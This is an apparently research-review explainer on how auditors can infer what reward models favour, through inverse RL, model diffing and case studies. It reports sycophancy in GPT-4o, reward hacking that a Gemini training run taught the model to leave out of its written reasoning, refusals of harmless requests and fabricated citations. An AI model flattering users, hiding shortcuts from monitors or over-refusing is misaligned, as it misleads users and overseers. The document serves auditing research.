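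The next step is to find features that the policy exploits to get undeserved reward. The method starts with responses already known to be exploitative, such as needlessly long ones, and identifies the features that contribute unusually much to their scores. GPT-4o then describes what the text behind each feature has in common. For length, this gave 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For excessive caution, it gave 19 features, including standard refusals and hedging.

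The paper says that the method finds these patterns without being told what to look for, which is true of the four groups but not of length itself. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a known problem, and the researchers admit that this limits its use for unexpected problems. An auditor could use it to learn what kind of verbosity a reward favoured, but it wouldn't have found Skywork's preference for triple spaces unless somebody had already collected examples of it.

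The features seem to affect the policy. When the team retrained it with the exploitative part of the score subtracted, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. This test requires the policy's weights, which outsiders don't have if the model is closed.

Another IRL method, in *Learning from Failures* (2025), gives extra weight to pairs that are difficult for the recovered reward. This is sensible because easy pairs rule out few rewards. The method counts a pair as difficult when the recovered reward is uncertain about it or contradicts known correct labels. An auditor could use the first criterion but wouldn't have the labels for the second.

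A developer with access to the reward scores and to versions of the policy saved throughout training can skip the recovery step and describe the real reward in words. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) does this with a method called Obj-Disco. A language model looks at how the policy's responses changed and proposes an objective, such as conciseness. The method keeps the proposal that best explains the scores, finds the prompts where the explanation is still worst, and has the language model propose another. Before accepting an objective, it checks that other language models can apply the description consistently and that the policy moved steadily towards or away from the objective.

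The resulting lists captured more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models, by the researchers' measure. In one case study, the method also revealed that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, a change that other methods rarely detected. An outsider could try the same search on scores from an IRL network, but the results would reflect the network's mistakes as well as the reward model's preferences.

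### Trade-offs in commercial models

A related study, *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers commercial models but infers something other than a reward model. It uses a model that psychologists built to explain why people are polite.

In the test, someone makes something, such as a cake or a poem, and asks a friend for an opinion. The prompt gives the friend's real opinion as a rating from one to five stars, and the chat model chooses what the friend would say from four descriptions and their negations. When the friend gives a cake one star, people who want to be both honest and kind often choose something indirect like "not amazing".

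In the psychological model, a speaker weighs three goals: telling the listener the truth, making the listener feel good, and coming across in a certain way, such as honest or kind. An option's score is the weighted sum of how well it serves each goal, and the chance of choosing it rises exponentially with its score. To calculate the scores, the researchers first ask the chat model which descriptions are literally true of which star ratings. They then find the weights that best explain its choices. The method requires only prompts and multiple-choice answers, so an outsider can use it.

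The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ChatGPT-4o. Versions that reason before answering put more weight on appearing honest than versions that don't. Models told to make the listener feel good put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on being informative, a pattern the researchers associate with sycophancy.

The fitted weights predicted held-out choices with about half the error of randomly chosen weights, so they capture something, but random weights are a weak baseline. A one-sentence instruction can also change the fitted weights a lot, so they describe how a model behaves under a given prompt rather than what its reward favoured.

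A second part of the study shows more directly why these weights are not the reward model's preferences. The researchers trained open Qwen and Llama models on two feedback datasets with either DPO or PPO. All four PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, but the Qwen policies put more weight on being informative than the Llama policies did. An auditor who treated this weight as a measure of the reward would have concluded that the developers had used different reward models.

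Policies trained on feedback data that stresses truthfulness and following instructions put more weight on being informative than those trained on data that stresses harmlessness. But the choice of base model seemed to matter more, in line with what Christian and colleagues found in reward models. The balance between seeming informative and seeming kind was a more promising measure. Under PPO, all four policies ended up at roughly 0.7, on a scale where 1 is fully informative, while under DPO the Qwen and Llama policies stayed further apart. The similarity under PPO might be a trace of the shared reward model, but four short training runs aren't enough to establish that.

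### What an outsider would have to do without

None of the three IRL studies tried to recover the reward behind a commercial chat model. The largest model in any of the main tests had about 8 billion parameters, and each policy had been trained against one fixed reward, not a mix of graders.

The missing reference policy is a bigger obstacle. Beigi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B before and after RLHF, and only training on the reward had changed the model, so any difference their network found had to come from that training. An auditor of a closed model would have to generate the four comparison responses with another model, perhaps an older version or an open model of similar ability. The network would then treat every difference between the two models as reward, as in the Gemma-to-Llama calculation, and could become very good at identifying the closed model's response while learning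 almost nothing about the real reward.

Nothing in the guessing game would reveal the mistake. The network's accuracy would probably go up, because two unrelated models are easier to tell apart than two versions of the same one. An outsider also couldn't check the recovered reward against the true one, as the researchers could in the published tests.

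## What does comparing two models' outputs reveal?

Comparing two models' outputs, which researchers call model diffing, works well for finding differences in style and formatting, but much less well for finding behaviour that appears only on certain prompts. For an auditor, it is the practical alternative to fitting a reward function. Auditors can use it on any two models that answer prompts, including closed ones, and it produces plain sentences such as "model A uses more tables". Those sentences describe the policies and don't establish whether the reward caused a difference.

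### Asking a language model what differs

The best-known method comes from Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, who call a trait on which two models differ a "vibe". It goes like this:

1. Collect both models' answers to the same prompts. Show GPT-4o five prompts at a time with both answers, and ask for traits on which they differ, such as a scale from formal to friendly.
2. Merge the suggestions and keep the traits that come up most often.
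3. On fresh prompts, have two other language models judge which answer is higher on each trait. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
4. Drop traits on which the judges barely agree or which hardly separate the models.
5. Train a simple classifier to work out from the remaining traits which model wrote which answer. Show GPT-4o the pairs that the classifier got wrong, ask for new traits, and repeat.

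The researchers measure how well a trait separates the models by scoring each pair of outputs +1 if model A's shows more of the trait, −1 if model B's does and 0 for a tie, then averaging the scores. If A is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs and B in 20, the average is 0.4.

In public conversations where users had compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. After three rounds of discovery, the discovered traits predicted which model wrote which answer with 80% accuracy. A list of ten common traits that GPT-4o wrote in advance gave 72% accuracy, so most of the accuracy did not require discovering new traits.

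VibeCheck can miss serious differences. In an earlier study, 200 people compared human answers with ChatGPT's and described how they differed. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT makes up facts and sticks to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these because they are weaknesses of GPT models generally. They also warn that running the method twice can produce different traits.

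### Counting features with a reader model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced most of the language model's judgement with counting. They feed each answer to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use a sparse autoencoder to break its internal state into features, most of which stand for something a person can name. The auditor needs the reader's weights but not those of the models being tested.

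About 61,500 of the features have short descriptions. For each of these, the method calculates the share of each model's answers in which the feature activates, then subtracts one share from the other. A language model rewrites the descriptions of the 200 features with the largest differences and summarises them as up to ten hypotheses. A judge then checks every answer for each hypothesised trait.

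On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than nine other leading models and clarified ambiguities 20 points more often. Across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, answers increasingly discussed trade-offs, and starting with GPT-4.1 they included personalised offers to say more.

The same comparisons cost two to eight times as much with language models alone, partly because the autoencoder's feature counts can be reused. But the method can only find traits that the autoencoder has learned to represent. Goodfire, which released this autoencoder, had also removed many features related to harmful content, making the method less useful to an auditor looking for harmful behaviour.

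### The two methods on the same data

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) ran improved versions of both methods on the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept another 500 prompts for testing.

In their language-model version, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. The researchers then replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same cluster. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis. The researchers apply the hypothesis to the model named in most of the cluster's original descriptions, and discard the cluster if that majority is below 65%.

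The main change to the autoencoder version was to show the reader the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

To test a hypothesis, a judge looks at each held-out pair without knowing which model the hypothesis favours, and decides whether the behaviour is stronger in one answer, in the other or in neither. This gives two measures:

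frequency = pairs where the judge picks either answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the judge picks the predicted model's answer / pairs where the judge picks either answer

Guessing the direction at random would give an accuracy of 50%. Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can give a rare but reliable behaviour the same score as a common but unreliable one. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time.

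The researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. They also compared a small Qwen model with a copy that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. These are some of the hypotheses from the language-model method:

| Model described | Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini preview | Uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% |
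| Gemini preview | Structures answers with headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% |

The Gemini changes were previously undocumented, and the researchers confirmed two of them by searching the text directly. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. Both methods detected the increase in tables, but the autoencoder method described it as more frequent use of pipes and hyphens, the characters that draw a table in plain text. Only the autoencoder method's descriptions explicitly included mathematical notation.

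With Qwen, both methods found the harmful advice. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder method probably missed this because it detects things that are present in a text, and short answers differ mostly in what they leave out.

Overall, the two methods did about equally well on frequency and accuracy. Accuracy averaged over 87% on the deliberately fine-tuned models, but on the two Gemini versions it was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder method. An ordinary update is apparently much harder to describe accurately than a deliberately introduced change.

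Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, and the hypothesis about tables got 1 out of 5. An auditor studying reward models should ignore that rating, because formatting is one of the things reward models most often have odd preferences about.

### Patterns that don't hold up

A language model asked to find patterns will usually propose some, whether or not they exist. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model reports false habits when it studies a single text or image model. They tried to replicate each reported habit with 100 new queries. For methods with no statistical test, they estimated that 40% to 95% of the reported habits were false.

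The remedy was to use half the queries to propose habits and the other half to test them, correcting for the number of habits tested. This cut the share of false discoveries to around the 10% target, but it also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. These figures don't transfer directly to comparisons of two models, but such comparisons can also produce false discoveries.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing two models and testing the differences it finds. The method groups prompts by topic, and a language model proposes a description of one difference between the two models for each group. Another language model then uses that description to guess which model wrote each held-out answer. The method keeps only the descriptions that pass a corrected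 significance test.

To check the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one surviving description matched the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a match. They then compared a Llama model with a copy in which they had edited ten facts, including one about Albania's capital. The edited copy kept drifting into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which a yes-or-no personality test had not detected.

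A description can pass the test even if parts of it are false. If a description mentions warmth, length and caution, length alone may be enough to identify the model. Pope and colleagues say their descriptions often combine several traits like this.

A stricter test of a description is whether a reader can use it to predict what a model will do. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave a language model one model's outputs and a description of how a second model differed, then asked it to predict the second model's outputs. Accuracy reached about 80%, or 90% when the description also drew on the models' internal structure. The basic version needs only inputs and outputs, but the models compared were small classifiers, such as decision trees that predict diabetes from a table of patient data. Predicting a chat model's full answers would be far harder.

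### The choice of prompts

Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model from an earlier study, fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both correctly detected that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these changes were only side effects of the fine-tuning.

The assumption that the user is female did show up when the researchers asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. They sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models, and the share that made the assumption was below 7% for both, with no significant difference. At that rate, the original set of 1,000 answers would have contained about four examples at most. A larger search, with 513 suitable prompts, gave the same result.

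The judge was also unreliable on this trait. It classified one answer as assuming a female user because the answer advised modest dress "especially for women", but classified another answer with the same phrase as neutral.

Pope and colleagues found a similar dependence on prompts when they studied a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences survived testing. On prompts that had the model continue text about particular people or things, about 10 of 50 survived. According to these, the altered model was vaguer and more often wrong. An auditor who used only the personality prompts would have reported no side effects.

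A broad set of prompts can also dilute a preference that depends on the topic. Suppose how-to guides make up 5% of the prompts, and training raises the share of guides with lists from 50% to 90%. Over all the prompts, lists become only 2 percentage points more common. Even if the auditor notices the increase, the hypothesis "model A uses more lists" leaves out that the change is limited to how-to guides. Testing each group of prompts separately, as Pope and colleagues do, helps, but only if one of the groups matches the topic the preference depends on.

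### The choice of comparison model

Suppose a chat model uses bold text in 80% of its answers. Its reference policy uses bold in 40%, the company's previous release in 78%, and a competitor's model in 85%. Depending on the comparison, the auditor would report that the use of bold had doubled, that it had barely changed, or that this model uses bold a little less than the competitor's does.

The reference policy is the best comparison for inferring a reward, but outsiders rarely have access to it.

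A previous release is easier to get, but the company may have changed the base model, the fine-tuning examples and several graders between the two releases. The Gemini preview's log-odds of using tables were 3.1 higher than the stable version's, and its log-odds of using equations were 0.8 higher. An outsider can't assume these are differences in reward, because they don't know whether the preview was even trained from the stable version.

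Comparing releases is most useful when a company has changed little else. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that model diffing could have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update before its release. An outsider could have tried this only after the release, and would have needed saved answers from the earlier version if OpenAI no longer offered it.

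When an auditor compares a model with a competitor's, any preference that the two reward models share tends to cancel out. This is a serious problem for the auditor, because the most common reward-model biases, such as those for bold text and confident wording, are the most likely to be shared. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of Grok-4 makes the problem worse by subtracting the highest rate among the other nine models, so a habit that Grok shares with even one of them can disappear from the results.

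A model's outputs can also differ from a competitor's for reasons unrelated to reward. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to certain maths problems with "I hope it is correct", while Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never does. Jiang and colleagues found the phrase in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data.

Comparing a model with human writers avoids the cancelling, since people don't share a reward model with it. VibeCheck made this comparison and reported that ChatGPT's answers were longer, more formal and contained more disclaimers than people's. But such a comparison also picks up differences between chat models and people that don't come from the reward model.

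### Which preferences show up

Length, formatting, tone and hedging are visible in a single answer and appear across many kinds of prompts, so they are fairly easy to find by comparing outputs.

Sycophancy is harder to detect because the auditor has to compare a model's outputs with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding problems and found that telling it "You are being evaluated" made its answers more structured and academic. The method works for any condition that can be added to the prompt, but the auditor has to think of the condition first.

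Invented facts are also a difficult case. The language-model method reported them in both the Qwen and Gemma models, with an accuracy of just over 70%. But the judge was told to use only the texts provided, so it couldn't look anything up.

Comparing outputs often misses rare preferences because the clustering step needs several similar descriptions to form a group. It also cannot reveal a preference that appears in neither model's outputs, such as the one for triple spaces.

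### What probabilities and weights add

Token probabilities can reveal preferences about text that a model rarely writes. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the probabilities that two models give to each word in a fixed set of documents to find groups of words that one model predicts better. Post-trained Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models predicted some kinds of dialogue better than their base versions did. The method needs probabilities for text the auditor chooses, so sampled answers aren't enough.

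*Diff Mining* (2026) also compares token probabilities, and detects hidden training objectives even from text unrelated to them. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) generate text while exaggerating the difference between a fine-tuned model's probabilities and the original's, which makes the model reproduce facts planted during fine-tuning. Access to token probabilities doesn't guarantee a more useful answer, though. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which the two Gemini versions differed most, they mainly found details such as whether an equation began with one dollar sign or two.

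An auditor who has both models' weights can compare their internal states directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent given this comparison was more than twice as good at identifying what a model had been fine-tuned for as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But those models had very narrow training, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces.

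## Can a habit seen from outside be traced to the reward model?

An outsider who sees only a model's outputs can rule out some causes of a habit but usually can't show that the reward model caused it. The best evidence comes from cases where the company later disclosed what had gone wrong. Users quickly noticed the habits in these cases, but the companies needed reward scores, training samples or a second training run to explain them.

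### Five possible causes

A chat model's habit can come from its pretraining text, the examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reused text that earlier models wrote, the system prompt, or the reward. Each cause should produce a somewhat different pattern in the outputs, but no pattern is unique to one cause.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Why the pattern isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The habit appears about equally in all settings, and also in base models and other companies' models | Other companies may use similar rewards |
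| SFT examples | Nearly identical phrases appear on prompts like those in the examples, as with Tülu 3's "I hope it is correct" | A reward can also favour a stock phrase |
| Reused text from earlier models | The habit continues in a new release after its original cause has gone | The company may still be using the old reward |
| System prompt | The habit starts or stops overnight, and disappears when the auditor removes the prompt | The prompt may bring out something the model learned in training |
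| Reward | The habit is strongest where the reward applied, and takes varied forms that share a favoured quality | SFT examples and system prompts can also target one setting |

The system prompt is the easiest cause to check, if the auditor can use the model without it. An auditor can sometimes check pretraining too, by testing an open base model. However, a reward model also inherits some values from its own base model. The other three causes all change the model's weights after pretraining, and outsiders rarely see the versions in between.

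Causes can also act in sequence. A reward can create a habit in one model, and the habit can then reach the next model through training text. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models probably spread this way.

### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins became noticeable in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

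The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of the options, called Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To compare the rates, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

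OpenAI points out that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly, so pretraining text is an unlikely explanation. But the system prompt could explain the pattern, because choosing Nerdy gave the model instructions to be playful and to acknowledge and enjoy the world's strangeness. A model might respond to those instructions by mentioning goblins even if no reward had ever favoured them, and OpenAI says the prompt partly explained the quirkiness.

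OpenAI found the missing evidence in the reward scores. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

This comparison is weaker than a test with counterfactual pairs. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The reward model may have favored the creature metaphors themselves or only the playful style that came with them, and OpenAI's account is compatible with both. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave especially high rewards to creature metaphors, but it also describes a process in which playful style is rewarded and some of the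 rewarded examples happen to contain a tic. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same responses and scoring them again would help to separate the two explanations, but OpenAI's account doesn't include such a test.

### How the goblins spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion.

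The formula that connects an ideal policy to its reward treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns on one kind of prompt can affect its answers to others. Suppose that "goblin" appeared in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.013% of other answers, and that training doubled both figures. The log-odds would rise by about 0.7 in each case, and an auditor using the formula would conclude that the reward favoured goblins equally strongly in both settings, even though this reward applied only in the Nerdy setting.

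OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. This drop didn't require retraining. If all Nerdy users had switched to settings where goblins appeared at the average rate for other responses, mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about two thirds with the same model. An auditor who tracks how often a habit appears in public conversations could easily mistake such a drop for the result of a change in training.

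GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI searched its SFT data and found many examples containing the two words. It also found that the names of other creatures had become tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward makes the tic more common in the model's responses, some of those responses become SFT examples, and the next round of training makes the model still more likely to produce the tic. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused responses and how much from the reward.

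### What an outsider could have found

Some of the evidence was available to anyone willing to send enough prompts.

| Evidence | Could an outsider have obtained it? |
|---|---|
| Goblins became more common after GPT-5.1 | Yes, with saved answers from the earlier model |
| The Nerdy personality mentioned them far more often | Yes, by sending the same prompts under each personality |
| GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often, even without Nerdy | Yes, by comparing the two releases |
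| The Nerdy reward tended to favour creature words | No, this required reward scores |
| Mentions also rose during training without the Nerdy prompt | No, this required samples from during training |
| GPT-5.5's SFT data contained creature words | No, this required the training data |

An outsider with the first two pieces of evidence could reasonably have guessed that training for the Nerdy personality had rewarded whimsical metaphors. That guess would have been about right, but blaming the system prompt would have been just as reasonable. Giving the same prompt to a model never trained for this personality might have helped distinguish the two explanations. If that model also produced a lot of goblins, the prompt could explain the pattern without any reward.

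Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 would have been more misleading. GPT-5.5 had no Nerdy personality, so an increase in mentions of goblins looks like the result of a reward that favours them everywhere. But according to OpenAI, the reward was for one setting, and the habit then spread to other settings and into training text.

The system prompt could also have hidden some of the evidence. After employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. Anyone who tested Codex with its standard instructions would have underestimated how strongly training had taught the habit. OpenAI later published a command that removes the goblin instructions, so users can now compare Codex's outputs with and without them.

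### GPT-4o's flattery

Outsiders also noticed the sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update within days, but some suspected a different cause from the ones OpenAI later gave. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* directed readers to posts by Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick, who write about AI, showing examples of the behaviour and a system prompt change that might have caused it.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". A longer account on 2 May described a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and the use of fresher data. Neither account lists the system prompt among the causes.

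A successful fix doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a habit, because a new system prompt can suppress a habit that came from training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm quickly, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. A decrease in flattery after Sunday's change would not have proved that the earlier prompt had caused it.

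OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. If so, there may be no single change that caused the flattery. Suppose that the main reward deducts 1 point for flattery, and two new signals add 0.6 and 0.5 points for it. Neither signal outweighs the deduction alone, but together they do, so removing either one would reverse the result.

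OpenAI could test this by retraining the model, leaving out one change at a time, but neither account reports such an experiment. OpenAI also says that user memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. An auditor who always starts with a new user account would miss any effect of memory.

The insiders had trouble even noticing the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because users in its trial liked it. The people with access to the rewards and training data therefore worked out the cause only after the public pointed out the habit.

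### When training hides the behaviour

In October 2026, Google disclosed that a model's text had become a worse guide to its behaviour during a small training run, which was not part of any production model. Training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google looked for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly.

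During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that training discouraged shortcuts, when it had mostly discouraged mentioning them. Checking the solutions would have revealed the mistake, but not why the mentions decreased. Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the decrease.

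### Fake citations, stage by stage

Researchers can separate some of the causes of a habit by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses this approach to study invented references. The hypothesis was that a reward might favour answers that look well sourced, and that a grader that doesn't check citations would rate fake ones as highly as real ones. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

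The study couldn't use closed models because their companies release only the finished version, so outsiders can't test an earlier version for the same behaviour.

Naboulsi used two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2, open models whose developers published the intermediate versions. The four versions of each were the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final release. The twelve versions answered 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine under four different prompts, giving 43,200 answers. Software looked up each citation in public databases, and a language model with web search checked most of those the databases couldn't confirm.

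On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were already 10 times as high after SFT. They were 17 times as high after DPO and remained so in the final versions. Someone who saw only the base and final figures might well blame the reward for a rise that had begun by the end of SFT.

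About four fifths of the increase in log-odds therefore came during SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards. The last stage, which in Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced no measurable further increase.

Part of the reason is that base models rarely cite anything. The base model of the smaller Tülu 3 gave a citation in 21% of its answers, compared with 62% after SFT and 80% after DPO. A model that doesn't cite can't invent a citation, so the low starting figure doesn't show that base models are careful.

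SFT may also have passed on the effects of another model's reward. Some of Tülu 3's SFT examples came from GPT-4o, so if a reward had taught GPT-4o to cite freely, Tülu 3 could have picked up the habit by imitation. Naboulsi's comparison of stages would correctly show that Tülu 3 acquired the habit during SFT, but the habit would have started with a reward at another company.

### What the citation prompts showed

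The clearest results came from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models and fell from 9% to 1% in the base models.

Asking for citations might lead to longer answers, which have more room for mistakes, so another prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. In the post-trained models, fabrication was 28 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for citations, so length doesn't explain most of the effect.

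Anyone can run these prompts on a closed model. The results would show when the model invents citations, but several causes could explain them. Post-training may have rewarded citations, or it may have taught the model to follow instructions, including instructions it can't follow honestly. Naboulsi concludes that the study can't separate these explanations, and that separating them would require changing the reward during training.

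Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most on questions about real but little-cited works, where the model probably can't recall the right answer and is most likely to invent one. This pattern could have strengthened the case that the reward caused the habit, but the data from the twelve versions didn't support it. Adding three more models increased the study's statistical power, and the estimate then pointed slightly the other way.

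The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the added models, fabricated citations in 48% of its answers to the neutral prompt and 72% when asked for citations, much like the post-trained models. Naboulsi doesn't know why. An auditor who used an open base model as the reference, assuming it had no such habits, could misjudge what later training had added.

In another experiment, Naboulsi built a simple grader that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and whether the author names looked plausible, and not whether the sources existed. After training on Tülu 3's answers, it preferred the answers of OLMo 2's final version to those of its base version in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. A reward that increased with the number of citations could therefore encourage this behaviour, but the result doesn't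 show that any of the real models were trained with one.

The exact fabrication rates are less reliable than the differences between stages. In a sample that one person labelled by hand, the checking system found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

### The limits of having the training records

Access to the training process doesn't guarantee an answer either. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether standard methods could find the training responses that taught a model a known habit.

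Nautiyal gave a small Qwen model ten examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some responses containing "QZXBT" received a large bonus. The methods had to find these responses.

The methods use gradients, which describe how a piece of training text would change the model's weights. If a response would push the weights in the same direction as learning to write "QZXBT", they give it a high score. Nautiyal took as many top-scoring responses as there were guilty ones, and about 40% of them were guilty, compared with the 9% expected from random guessing.

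That result is less of a success than it looks, because ranking the responses by gradient size alone, without reference to "QZXBT", did about as well, at 39–42%. The training algorithm changes the weights only when responses to the same prompt earn different rewards. The bonus created such differences, so large gradients mostly marked the steps where the model was learning at all. Among the early steps where it was learning, every method was close to chance.

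Scoring each response separately gave unstable results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the main method scored between 0.45 and 0.63 across five sets of responses. Two sets from the same saved model scored 0.62 and 0.53, a large enough difference to change the verdict. But the gradients of the "QZXBT" text alone pointed in the right direction in all three training runs, so methods that examine individual words may eventually work better.

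Retraining gave a much clearer answer. In a similar earlier setup, Nautiyal removed the boosted responses and trained the model again. The share of test prompts on which the habit appeared fell by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference. Retraining a commercial model to test every suspected cause of a habit would be very expensive.

In the experiment, three runs that differed only in their random seed produced the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. An auditor who saw only the outputs of the three finished models could have inferred large differences between their rewards, when the rewards were the same.

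Real habits may be harder to trace than "QZXBT", whose cause was deliberately concentrated. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread so widely across a preference dataset that filtering it out meant removing much of the data.

### Proving the harm without the source

Researchers in AI forensics, the investigation of AI systems after an incident, have reached a similar view of what outsiders can prove. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document the assistant looks up, a malicious prompt or a model update.

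In this case, an outside regulator builds a surrogate model that imitates the assistant's behaviour. With it, the regulator can show that the harm is systematic, but not whether it comes from the model or from what the model was given to read. The firm that uses the assistant can investigate further because it has the prompts, documents and logs. It finds that the corrupted document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. Only the company that built the model can examine the training examples.

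A surrogate trained to copy a flattering model will flatter regardless of whether the original's habit came from a reward, SFT examples or a system prompt.

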